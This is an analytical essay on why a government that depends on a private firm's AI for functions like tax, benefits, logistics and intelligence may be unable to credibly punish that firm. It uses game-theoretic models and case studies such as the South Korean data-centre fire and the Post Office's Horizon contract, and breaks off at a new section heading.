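# Credibility of state threats against a firm whose AI runs government operations

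## Why a state may be unable to punish a firm it depends on

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) bought from private companies for work such as choosing which tax returns to audit and sorting satellite photographs. A government that relies on one company for such work may find it hard to punish that company, because the punishment would also stop the work.

Suppose a country pays one firm to run the AI that assesses every tax return and calculates and sends every benefit payment. The civil servants who used to do this have retired or moved to other jobs. Investigators then find that the firm has broken the law, for example by using taxpayers' records to train a product that it sells to banks. Prosecutors can bring charges, but a trial would take years. The only penalty a minister could impose this week is a ban on government business with the firm, but benefit payments would stop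 the day the ban took effect. Pensioners and families would go without money long before another supplier could take over. The minister has the legal authority to order the ban but is unlikely to use it, and the firm's managers can work that out too.

Tax and benefit systems move enough money to make such a stoppage frightening. The US Internal Revenue Service opened its filing season on 26 January, and by 10 April it had received about 120 million individual returns and paid about 80 million refunds worth $274 billion (IRS, 2026). Refunds averaged roughly $26 billion a week.

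The minister's threat is not credible. A threat is credible when its target believes the maker would carry it out because doing so would serve the maker's interests at that point. A minister may sincerely mean a threat when making it but later find that acting on it would be ruinous. A firm that can foresee this will not worry much about the threat.

Punishing the operating firm, the company whose AI runs the government function, would be more ruinous for a state that depends on it heavily. Dependence is the harm the state would suffer if the firm's service stopped, given the replacements available. A state can therefore depend more on a firm that runs a routine service with no substitute than on one that runs a vital service with a rival supplier on standby. Dependence is related to reversal cost, which is the total expense and disruption of moving a function away from the operating firm.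 In the hypothetical case, the missed payments after a sudden ban measure dependence, while the reversal cost would include the new contract, retraining staff and perhaps two years of running the old and new systems side by side.

A state in this position has three heavy penalties available. Exclusion bars a firm from government contracts, whether by suspension, by debarment (a ban for a set period) or by a finding that the firm endangers national security. It is quick, but it can end the service as well as the firm's contracts. Breakup is a legal order that splits a firm into separate companies or makes it sell a business. This takes years in court and may divide the team that keeps the service going. In a seizure, the state takes control of a firm or its assets, permanently or for a time. In theory this keeps the machines running, but engineers can still resign.

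### From products to services

States have always had suppliers they could not easily replace, but with AI the government may now hold little once it has paid. David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, describes a move "from products to services, from selling to leasing, from materiel to subscriptions" in *Non-State Entities and National Security* (2026), a wider essay on companies and state power.

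Under the older arrangement, an army owns the equipment it buys, such as a tank. If it has a dispute with the manufacturer, the manufacturer can refuse to supply spare parts. That will cause problems after some months, but the army can still use the tank in the meantime.

A hosted AI model, by contrast, is a very large file of numbers that stays on computers the firm owns or rents. An official's software sends a request over a network, and the firm's computers run the model and return an answer, so every use needs the firm's cooperation at that moment. If the firm closes the account, the service ends within minutes. If it swaps in a newer version of the model, or alters the instructions and filters around it, the same tax return may get a different risk score on Tuesday than it got on Monday, even though the tax office has changed nothing. A manufacturer cannot raise the price of a tank the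 army already has, but the customer pays for a hosted model by use or by term, so the firm can ask for a higher price at the next renewal, by which time the office has built its routines around the service.

A contract can forbid a supplier from restricting service or using the government's reliance to raise its price. But if the supplier breaks the contract, the state gets a claim in court, which won't get benefits paid on time. Kris points to suppliers that have already limited what a state could do with a live service. Microsoft blocked Israeli surveillance in Gaza, and Elon Musk restricted access to the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. Kris has no example of a supplier using a government's reliance to raise its price, so for AI that risk is still an inference from the form of the deal.

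Leasing also lets the customer leave. During a cost-cutting drive in 2025, the US Treasury limited licence renewals to six months at a time for one platform, which supports an IRS data warehouse and several AI tools. A government on a six-month lease can leave twice a year if it has an alternative. Some AI systems are not leased. A government that runs a copy of a model on its own computers is closer to owning it, as it would own a tank, and some agencies build their own systems.

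### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Whether the hypothetical case resembles anything real depends on what the AI does for the government function. Some AI only assists staff, so if it were switched off tomorrow, the work would continue more slowly or less accurately. Other AI runs the function, and the work would stop without it. Having a human sign the decisions doesn't show which kind is in use. An official who approves a thousand machine recommendations a day may be unable to produce one alone, while a program may act unsupervised on a task that three clerks could take over again next week.

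The fullest official account of AI in federal tax administration is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies for Congress. The IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, against ten in August 2022. Use has grown, but by less than these counts suggest, because 43 of the 126 had begun before August 2022 and were listed only later. Contractors had some part in about 80 per cent of the 126, and 77 were still in development. In most of the uses aimed at fraud or non-compliance, the software gives a case a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to pursue it. The IRS also has voice bots and chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions, and these handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. Losing the bots would make telephone queues much longer, but the IRS could still process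 returns.

The IRS has already lost some of its AI by accident. By May 2025 a team under its chief technology officer had shrunk by half, two staffing contracts had lapsed, and the agency had paused or suspended support for ten of the team's eleven AI projects. The next filing season still went ahead. This is weak evidence, because the team's work consisted largely of trials, but it suggests that the IRS depends less on AI than the hypothetical agency does. Use of AI can also depend on staff. An official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for picking returns to audit, because it might no longer have enough people to carry out the audits.

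Britain offers the best-documented example in benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In July 2025 it was the department's only machine learning model in live service at scale, according to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP says the model finds fraud risk about three times as well as a random sample and helped to more than halve this kind of fraud. The model's contribution to that fall seems small. The department's top civil servant told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 flagged requests that a human agent then rejected, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* If a supplier threatened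 to switch off a tool like this, the department would stand to lose less than £2 million a year.

In *Social Security Benefits*, a minister's written answer to Parliament on 9 February, Western (2026) confirmed that DWP automates decisions "in some areas" and that claimants may ask for a human to review them. This automation may be ordinary software applying fixed rules rather than AI. In April, Western added that the department did not currently use generative AI to help people directly in making claims.

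The US Defense Logistics Agency buys and stores supplies for the American armed forces and must estimate how long each vendor will take to deliver. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), an article the agency published, describes how its planners trained a model on ten years of purchasing records. In March 2025 they used it to change 165,000 delivery estimates, with exceptions where colleagues objected. The planners ran the project themselves, so no outside firm could withdraw the model as it might withdraw a hosted one. The agency still forecast what the forces would order using five older statistical methods, each based on a single variable, and simply replaying past demand was three percentage points more accurate than its published forecast. Since the agency could fall back on past demand, losing a forecasting model would probably do little to interrupt supplies.

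The same agency had nearly 200 AI "bots" running autonomously by September 2026, according to its chief information officer (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). Autonomy only means that nobody supervises each step, so this does not show that the agency matches the hypothetical case. In August, a deputy director at the agency's new AI centre said that AI was there to augment staff and never to replace them, but officials who want nervous employees to cooperate have a reason to say so (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*, written for the agency's press office).

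US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, comes closer to depending on one firm. It uses the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines flight paths, ship trackers, satellite images and classified intelligence in one interface. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, data specialists sat beside the command's operators and built about 33 apps in Maven in two weeks. One of them summarises the past day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people hours. The command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that "there's not much else, at least right now, on the market" to match Maven. If the command lost Maven, its aircraft would still fly, and people could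 write the daily summary again. But it would lose dozens of tools at once in the middle of a war, and Samuelson's comment suggests it would have few other places to rebuild them.

Intelligence is the hardest area to judge. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery, told a House subcommittee on 16 April 2026 that computer vision from the Maven programme helps analysts by detecting objects automatically, and that they use it to decide what to look at first (Bredenkamp, 2026, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*). But a year earlier, according to the trade site Executive Gov, the previous director said that the agency routinely used AI to produce intelligence without human involvement and put a standard label on it. If any documented government work already stops when the AI stops, it is most likely the production of this intelligence,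 though the agency still employs analysts to interpret images and produces other intelligence too.

Other agencies had made less progress. *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency was still in a 90-day push to build an agency-wide AI platform and had adopted the Model Context Protocol for it. This open standard gives models a common way to connect to data and tools, so the agency should be able to change models without rebuilding every connection.

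No tax, benefit, logistics or intelligence function is publicly known to have reached the condition of the hypothetical case, in which the whole function stops if one firm's AI does. But the public record is incomplete where dependence may be greatest. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, including its one recommendation. Assistance can also become dependence without any announcement, as staff leave or the work outgrows them. Bredenkamp expects the volume of data reaching the geospatial agency to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and an agency that hires for a third of its workload has no staff to do the rest manually.

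### What the question is

A state may be unable to punish a firm it depends on even when it has full legal authority over that firm. In the hypothetical case, the courts still sit, the police answer to ministers, and parliament can pass any law it likes about the firm. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists tools that states keep against AI companies, including antitrust suits, fines, export controls and even cutting a firm off from the electricity grid. The paper also objects to treating states and companies as rivals in a zero-sum fight, since each can strengthen the other as well as weaken it. Dependence can do both, because the service that makes the state more capable also means that punishing the firm would do the state more harm.

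A state that has the power to punish a firm running its operations may still do better to back down, because the punishment would also damage the government's own work. Whether it would do better depends on the penalty, the firm and the moment. What the firm believes about this also matters, because the two sides can misjudge each other. A firm may wrongly believe itself indispensable, and a government may carry out its threat despite damage that outsiders thought it would refuse to accept. The main recent case to examine on this point is the Pentagon's 2026 removal of Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic.

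Whether a state can punish the firm can also depend on the penalty and the timing. A ban that covers only new contracts does not interrupt current payments. A ban on all dealings would be unthinkable during the filing season but might be merely disruptive in August. Kris worries more about accountability, since the directors of these companies do not answer to voters. If a state depends on a firm too much to enforce the law against it, the firm's directors decide, in practice, how much of the law it will obey.

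## When carrying out a threat costs the state more than it gains

Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied situations like that of the minister who could ban the benefits firm but probably won't. The simplest version of the game has three moves. The state threatens a penalty if the firm breaks a rule. The firm then complies or breaks the rule. If it breaks the rule, the state either punishes it or backs down.

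Game theorists solve such a game from the last move to the first, because a sensible player looks ahead to what the other will do next. The economist Reinhard Selten made this reasoning precise in 1965 with a concept he called subgame perfection, according to Econlib's biography of him. It rules out any plan that includes a move the player would not want to make when the time came, and a threat to impose a ruinous ban is usually such a plan.

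### Working back from the last move

Suppose the firm has already defied the state. Punishing it would now bring B, the direct benefit of stopping the misconduct, and R, the value of deterring later misconduct by this firm or by others that are watching. The state would also suffer disruption of d per month for the T months it takes to get a replacement working, and it would pay M to migrate data, software and staff. It punishes if the benefits at least match the costs:

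B + R ≥ dT + M

This is the credibility condition, and its right-hand side is the reversal cost. That cost tends to grow the longer a firm runs a function, but the model treats it as fixed. When the condition holds and the firm knows it, the firm complies unless it would gain more from defiance than it would lose from the punishment. When the condition fails, the firm can defy the state safely, whatever the minister has said. Even when a threat is credible, the state incurs dT + M only if the firm defies it.

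Suppose that d is $2 billion a month, T is 6 months, M is $3 billion and B + R is $10 billion. Punishing the firm then costs the state 2 × 6 + 3 = $15 billion, which leaves it $5 billion worse off than backing down, so the threat is not credible. If the state had a second supplier on standby that could take over in one month, the cost would fall to 2 × 1 + 3 = $5 billion and the threat would become credible. The break-even point is three and a half months, when the cost equals B + R.

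Cheaper migration would not have the same effect, because a six-month stoppage would still cost 12 even if M fell to zero. If a government makes its data easy to move but has nobody ready to receive it, its threat is still not credible.

The condition leaves out the cost of keeping the standby, because the state has paid it whether or not it punishes the firm. It also leaves out the harm to the firm, so a penalty that would bankrupt the firm is no more credible than one that would do it little harm, if both would stop the service for six months.

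### What a sudden stop costs

Few governments have had their main computer systems stop all at once, so there is little evidence on realistic values of d and T. The best recent case is a fire on 26 September 2025 at the main data centre of South Korea's National Information Resources Service, in Daejeon. It broke out while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries, and it halted 709 government systems. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* lists some of the effects. The public lost the use of the main government portal and of mobile identity cards just before the Chuseok holiday. Bereaved families had trouble booking cremations, and companies could not use the state procurement system. Civil servants lost their email and used private messaging apps instead. Their shared drive burned with no backup, and the fire destroyed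 more than 850 terabytes of data, according to Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*.

Three days after the fire, the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 core systems the fire had damaged directly (Lee, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, 2025). By day 13 it had restored 27.2 per cent of the 709 systems. It had restored about 450 by 23 October, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), and the last of them on 29 December. It announced the full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire. Even among the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks, and ten of those took more than four. They were delayed because the centre's manual set no target recovery times, so staff began with the worst-damaged rooms, according to Financial News'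 *BAI* (2026), an account of the Board of Audit and Inspection's findings.

T was long mainly because the state had no standby. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, none of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server, which takes over as soon as the main one fails. Across the whole Daejeon centre, 4.3 per cent of systems had one. The government had finished building a backup centre at Gongju in May 2023 but had still not brought it into operation. Bizhankook reported that the finance ministry cut a budget request for the centre from 7.4 billion won to 4.3 billion, a saving of just over $2 million.

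A study that the auditors commissioned put the total damage at 351.1 billion won. That is about $260 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), which notes that the figure includes social costs. The monthly d can only be estimated roughly, because the systems came back gradually. Assuming they did so at a steady rate between the known dates, the 95 days amount to about 31 days with everything off, so a complete stop cost roughly $250 million a month. The American economy is about sixteen times larger, so proportional damage there would be around $4 billion a month. That figure covers hundreds of systems together, so the example's d of 2 would suit a large country that had put much of its administration in one firm's hands.

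The fire is only loosely comparable to a ban on an AI supplier. It destroyed buildings and data, which a ban would not do, but South Korea still had its own software and the people who ran it, and nobody was resisting the recovery. A state that breaks with the firm that runs its operations may have neither the software nor the people, which would lengthen T. A rival model that could do the same work through the same connections would shorten T.

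People also improvise, which lowers d. When South Korea's disease control agency lost its reporting system for a month, within a day it had moved the most urgent notifications to a telephone hotline and set up ordinary online forms for many of the rest. The forms recorded 3,913 cases of a group of common notifiable diseases, compared with 4,098 in the official system after it recovered. Before the outage, an official might have expected the loss of disease surveillance to do much more harm.

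For payment systems, d is smaller than the total value of the payments that stop. If a month of IRS refunds, at the filing season's rate of $26 billion a week, arrived a month late, taxpayers would still get the money, and interest at 6 per cent a year would come to a little over half a billion dollars. That figure leaves out most of the harm, which would fall on households that had counted on the money for rent.

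Shortening T is slow even for a government with strong reasons to hurry. The National Assembly voted 343.4 billion won for better recovery systems and for moving out of the ageing centre, nearly as much as the fire had cost. The aim is to have the most important systems running again within an hour of a disaster, according to 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*. But 한 (2026), in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*, reported that the government does not expect to finish recovery systems for 97 major services until 2028. A second data centre also protects only against fires and similar disasters. A threat against the firm that operates the systems is credible only if someone else can run the standby.

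### Why an unlikely punishment can still deter

A state that fails the credibility condition may still get its way, because the firm rarely knows all the numbers. Let q be the chance of punishment as the firm's managers see it, L the firm's loss if the state punishes it, and g its gain from defiance. The firm complies if

qL ≥ g

The deterrence condition is that the firm's expected loss from defying the state exceeds its gain. For example, a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 20, so it deters any defiance worth less than 20 to the firm.

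The managers may doubt the threat because they are unsure whether the credibility condition holds. Suppose they know that punishment would cost the state 15 but not how much the minister cares about the misconduct. They think B + R is equally likely to be anywhere from 7 to 17. The minister would punish only if it were above 15, which is a fifth of the range, so q is 20 per cent. The managers may comply even though they think the minister would probably back down. A half-finished standby that lowered the state's cost to 12 would raise q to 50 per cent, so even incomplete preparation can make the threat more credible.

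The calculation assumes that managers weigh a loss in strict proportion to its probability. They could be more cautious than that if the firm might not survive a ban, or less cautious if they expect to leave before the ban arrives. L also varies widely, since a firm with many other customers may lose little from a break with one government. Each time the state threatens and backs down, the managers learn something about B + R, and q is lower for the next threat.

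A state can raise q only by changing its own incentives or the firm's beliefs about them. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) analysed the kind of threat whose maker "has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after". The maker still has a reason to commit itself in advance, because a threat that works never needs carrying out. It can stake its reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party that makes retreat expensive, or delegate the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who does not answer for the damage. An independent official with power to exclude contractors would be such an agent, provided that the minister could not overrule the official once benefit payments were at risk.

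Loopholes weaken these commitments. Once the firm has defied the state, the threat has failed, and both sides would prefer to avoid the penalty. If the rule punishes "serious" misconduct, both have a reason to agree that this misconduct was not serious. Schelling therefore wanted threats tied to visible acts, with as little room as possible for judgement.

Schelling observes that ending a foreign aid programme may hurt both donor and recipient so much that the recipient does not take the threat seriously. If the donor instead makes a small cut for each small misuse of funds, the recipient can believe the threat, and the first few cuts will persuade any recipient that doesn't. This method requires a penalty that can be divided into small parts. A state can withhold part of a firm's fee, but it may not be able to shut down only part of a tax system that depends on the firm's AI.

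If a penalty cannot be divided into smaller ones, the state can instead threaten a chance of imposing it. Schelling (1980) worked this out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and goes unpunished, and ends up at minus X if punished. It gives way once the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X), so if X is 4, any chance above 20 per cent is enough. This is the deterrence condition again, with g equal to 1 and L equal to 1 + X.

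Threatening certain punishment would also deter, and if the threat works, the state doesn't have to carry it out, however large it is. But threats sometimes fail because the target misunderstands them or has motives that the state did not foresee. Suppose, again for illustration, that this happens one time in five, and that the state gains 1 from compliance and loses 10 by carrying out the punishment. Threatening certain punishment is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the state would do better to make no threat. Threatening a chance of punishment of just over 20 per cent is worth about 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.4.

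A credible risk has to come from something that the minister starts but no longer fully controls. If the minister only promised to roll a die, an unlucky roll would leave the original choice, a loss of 15 against a gain of 10, and the minister would ignore the result. Schelling imagined a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. Neither wants a crash, but at that speed one could happen without anybody choosing it. A government runs a similar risk when it opens a criminal investigation into its operating firm, or lets a short contract run close to its end while the two sides argue. Either could end in a stoppage that no minister would have ordered. Like the driver, the government shares the risk until the other side decides.

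### Reputation

R may make up much of the left-hand side of the credibility condition. Of the 10, stopping one firm's misuse of taxpayers' records might contribute 2 or 3, and the lesson to everyone else would contribute the rest. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) raised a serious difficulty for R.

A chain has a shop in each of twenty towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war that leaves both with nothing. The chain's only reason to fight is to frighten off later rivals. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals, so the chain will share, and the twentieth rival will enter. Since that rival will enter whatever happens in the nineteenth town, the chain has no reason to fight there either. The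 same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain shares twenty times, earning 40. If it had fought the first three rivals, scared off the next fourteen and shared with the last three, it would have earned 76.

If a government expects twenty disputes with suppliers before it leaves office, the same steps reduce its R to zero. Selten did not think real people would behave this way, and described a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He suspected that a good account of human decisions would need a theory of limited rationality.

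Later economists restored the reputation argument with a much smaller change. Rosenthal argued in 1981 that players should put a probability on every later choice in the game, instead of treating those choices as certain, and then work backwards. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that if rivals see a small chance that the chain likes fighting, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on. Sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary.

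Even a tiny chance that the government is vindictive can be enough to make a firm comply. Suppose that each firm gains half a unit if the government yields and loses half a unit if it punishes. In a single dispute, a firm would defy the government unless it thought the chance was at least one half. With ten disputes still to come, a chance of 1 in 1,024, or one half to the tenth power, is enough in Kreps and Wilson's model. The firm in the first dispute complies because it expects even an ordinary government to act vindictively to protect its reputation. This effect fades as the last dispute approaches, and firms begin to test the government.

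So R can be real, but it may not carry over from one supplier to another. When a government bans a caterer, it shows that it will act when dT + M is close to zero. The firm that runs tax assessment can accept this and still expect the government to back down in its own case. To change that firm's mind, the government would have to punish a supplier that it could barely manage without.

### Why the state pays again

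A state's promise to pay a supplier the agreed price and nothing more has the same credibility problem as a threat to punish. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist governments kept rescuing loss-making state enterprises, and that the managers learned to count on it. He called this a soft budget constraint. Under a hard budget constraint, a firm closes when its money runs out. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys the large literature that followed.

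Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in a 1995 model why even a government that dislikes rescues will keep making them. In an illustrative version, the firm chooses a project that costs the state 10 to start. A good project finishes on time and pays for itself. A bad one has nothing to show at the deadline and needs another 10, after which it will be worth 15. The state would never have agreed at the outset to spend 20 on something worth 15, but at the deadline the first 10 is already spent and another 10 buys something worth 15, so the state pays. The firm expects this and doesn't believe the state's threat to stop funding a bad project. Since it profits from the work for as long as the funding lasts, it has little reason to avoid bad projects.

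Dewatripont and Maskin found that funding can be harder to extend when it comes from several lenders. A new lender who knows less about the project gains less from continuing it, and may refuse. But such refusals also end slow projects that would have been worth finishing. The state, too, may be right to pay the second 10 by the time it has to choose.

An operating firm that is going bankrupt can expect the state to rescue it, just as it can expect to escape a ban, because its closure would cost the state dT + M in either case. The firm could also run out of money on purpose. Schelling borrowed the term "coercive deficiency" from the economist Arthur Smithies for the tactic of deliberately spending an annual budget so early that the need for more becomes irresistible. A firm that runs benefit payments could do the same with a fixed fee.

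### What the model leaves out

The model treats the state as a single decision-maker that weighs all the costs and benefits. In practice, a prosecutor may count the whole benefit of punishing the firm and bear none of the disruption, while the benefits ministry bears nearly all of it. With the figures used earlier, the prosecutor would punish the firm even at a cost of 15, because that cost falls on others. The ministry might resist even at a cost of 5 if deterring other firms is not its job. To estimate q, a firm therefore has to work out who will make the final decision, and that can change with a reshuffle or an election.

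Leaders also act from anger or pride. An insult from a firm's chief executive can make a president want to punish the firm more than the public benefits would justify, which makes a threat credible even when carrying it out would do more damage than a calmer person would accept. Schelling noted that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the damage, but thought this was easiest for people who really did want it that badly. Pride can also make leaders reluctant to punish, since a minister who chose the firm and praised it in public may tolerate a lot of misconduct before admitting the mistake.

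Finally, either side may misjudge the costs, as even the people running the systems did after the South Korean fire. The centre put the damage at 59.7 billion won, counting buildings, equipment and clearing up, but the auditors' figure was almost six times as high. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported that the government took 13 days to establish that 709 systems had stopped, not 647. The government had no reliable list of which stoppages would do the most harm until August 2026, when it finished re-ranking 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives rather than by number of users (한, 2026, *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*).

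A minister who made the same proportional error in the worked example would estimate the cost at about 2.6 instead of 15, ban the firm to gain 10, and learn the true cost only when the payments stopped. The opposite error, overestimating the cost, makes a state back down from threats that would gain it more than they cost. This error is easy to make because the operating firm usually knows more than anyone else about how long a replacement would take, and it benefits from a high estimate.

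## How dependence grows until reversal is unaffordable

Governments rarely choose to depend heavily on one firm. An agency accepts a cheap offer, connects its data to the new service, lets experienced staff leave without replacing them and switches off the old system. It then finds uses for the new system that the old one never had. Each step may make sense at the time, but it also makes going back more expensive, and little in an office's routine work brings that cost down again.

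### Cheap entry offers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, announced in August 2025 that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). That month it also offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government for $1 and priced Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under the programme, and about 3.4 million people had access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA has not said how many of those people rely on the tools.

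The $1 price for ChatGPT and Claude ended on 30 September 2026. Under a 27-month deal that GSA announced that month, agencies now pay for ChatGPT by the amount of text it processes, at half the usual rate and with no minimum spend. GSA's price list, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI), offers Claude at a 40 per cent discount until January 2029. Gemini still costs 47 cents until February 2027.

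An agency that barely uses ChatGPT will hardly notice the change, but one that has built it into daily work now has a bill that grows with that work. GSA credits its AI agreements with savings of about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each employee with access. If that estimate is right, it roughly indicates how much more agencies may have to pay when the discounts end.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, warned in March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". So far her warning looks too pessimistic, because several rivals were on the same price list and the government kept a large discount. The renewals due around the end of 2028 will be a better test, because by then agencies will have had more than three years to get used to the tools.

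At this first stage, an agency loses little except the habit of comparing suppliers before committing to one. It can hold a proper competition within months if rival suppliers are still interested.

### Connecting the data and the staff

A low price is not enough to create dependence, as Microsoft found in 2021. After Russian hackers exploited a flaw in one of its products to steal federal documents, the company offered agencies a one-year free trial of a tool for investigating attacks. Fewer took it up than Microsoft had hoped. It then offered a bundle of security products, free for up to a year, along with consultants who would work inside the agencies to install the products and train staff on them.

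Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that they had advised agencies to drop rival products as redundant, and had expected few customers to undo the installation once it was finished. When the free period ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began to pay for the upgraded licence, which had a retail price nearly 60 per cent higher than the one many federal employees had used before. Microsoft replied that it had been answering an urgent request from the administration, and that agencies were free to go elsewhere. Both accounts can be true, because an agency may be legally free to leave and still find that leaving costs more than the higher fee. ProPublica later cited the episode as a warning about the dollar deals.

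The equivalent work with AI is linking a model to case files, giving it permission to read them, and writing and testing the instructions that make its answers usable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, so many of them must have been doing this work at the same time. An agency that leaves its supplier has to repeat much of it for the next model. That probably takes weeks for a chatbot that drafts letters, but it could take a year or more for a system that scores tax returns, because the agency would need to check that the new model does not treat some taxpayers worse than the old one did. Open standards for connecting models to data, such as the one the Defense Intelligence Agency has adopted, reduce the time it takes to link a new model but not the time it takes to check it.

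Staff also grow attached to AI tools. Tillipman told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her Claude account and the projects in it. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cites, 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency banned a popular tool, some staff might keep using it.

### When the people leave

A tax office that lets software choose its audits needs fewer people who can choose them by hand. It can shrink without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty as people retire, and nothing goes wrong for years because the software does the work. But much of what those people knew was never written down, such as which kinds of business tend to hide income, or which odd-looking claims usually have an innocent explanation. New recruits would need years to learn this, mostly from experienced colleagues,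 who have by then left.

Britain lost this kind of knowledge about designing nuclear submarines. It ordered the first three boats of its Astute class in 1997, years after its engineers had finished designing the previous class. The workforce at the Barrow-in-Furness shipyard fell from about 13,000 around 1990 to roughly 3,000 in the early 2000s. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its submarine engineers and handed responsibility for the design to the contractor, which left few officials able to spot problems early. In 2003 the programme had to bring in help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. By 2009 the three boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget.

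Lost skills explain only part of that. A history of the programme by the research organisation RAND also describes trouble with new design software and a contract that fixed prices before the design was mature. A benefits office is also much simpler than a nuclear submarine. But even with money, a shipyard and a strong reason to hurry, the ministry could not quickly reassemble a team that had dispersed, and it was lucky that an ally had kept one.

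### Retiring the old system

Once the new service works, paying to maintain the old one looks wasteful. Switching it off removes the fallback, and later uses of the new system may never have had one. The state-owned British Post Office has depended in this way for many years on Horizon, the Fujitsu system that runs its branches. Horizon's faults led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran post offices, so few public bodies have had a stronger reason to drop a supplier.

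The Post Office signed the contract in 1999 and began looking for new suppliers in 2012. Since then it has spent more than £600 million on deals to keep Horizon going, according to BBC figures repeated by Asian Trader. It did not fully own the software its branches depended on, and bought some of the rights only in 2023, for £10 million. It also tried to build its own replacement for £200 million by March 2024, but the project fell so far behind that it had to extend Fujitsu's contract. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal* reported that the cost of the replacement had risen to as much as £2 billion. The Post Office then abandoned the project and planned to spend £492 million on outside suppliers instead, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

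In November 2025 the Post Office extended Fujitsu's Horizon contract by a year, to March 2027, for £41 million. The public notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (Post Office, 2025), gives the contract's total value as £2.479 billion, compared with about £847 million at the start, though some of the rise may be inflation. The law allowed the extension because it was worth less than half of the original contract, at 4.8 per cent. Since that limit applies to each extension separately, a contract can almost triple in value without any single extension coming near the limit.

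The notice also explains why the Post Office could not simply change supplier. Horizon uses outdated versions of programming languages and combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. Moving it would disrupt branches, complicate the transfer of data and risk losing know-how. The Post Office had an incentive to stress these difficulties, because the extension was lawful only if a switch was impractical. It has since hired the consultancy Accenture to take over the daily running of the existing Horizon, which the notice had made sound impossible.

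That takeover depends on Fujitsu's cooperation. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, Accenture, which will also develop the back end of the new branch system, will work with Fujitsu to transfer "the knowledge, ways of working and key people". A supplier that is leaving on agreed terms, with money still to earn, has reason to cooperate. A firm that the state had just banned or broken up would have less reason to help, so replacing it may cost more than replacing a supplier that leaves amicably.

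Even if Fujitsu leaves in 2027, the Post Office will have spent 15 years looking for a way out, and the notice allows for a delay of six to 12 months. By then the Post Office may depend on Accenture instead. It has already given Accenture £54 million of back-office work without a competition, on the grounds that no other supplier could do it, according to The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office*.

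Horizon's five-in-one design also illustrates the last step of the ratchet, in which new functions accumulate. An agency that uses an AI service to assess claims can easily let the same service answer claimants' letters, then forecast next year's spending from the claims and letters. To leave, the agency must either move all three functions at once or keep the new system exchanging data with the old one during the move. Somebody may remember how to assess claims by hand, but if nobody ever made the forecast by hand, the agency would have to invent a manual method or do without.

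### Why each renewal looks sensible

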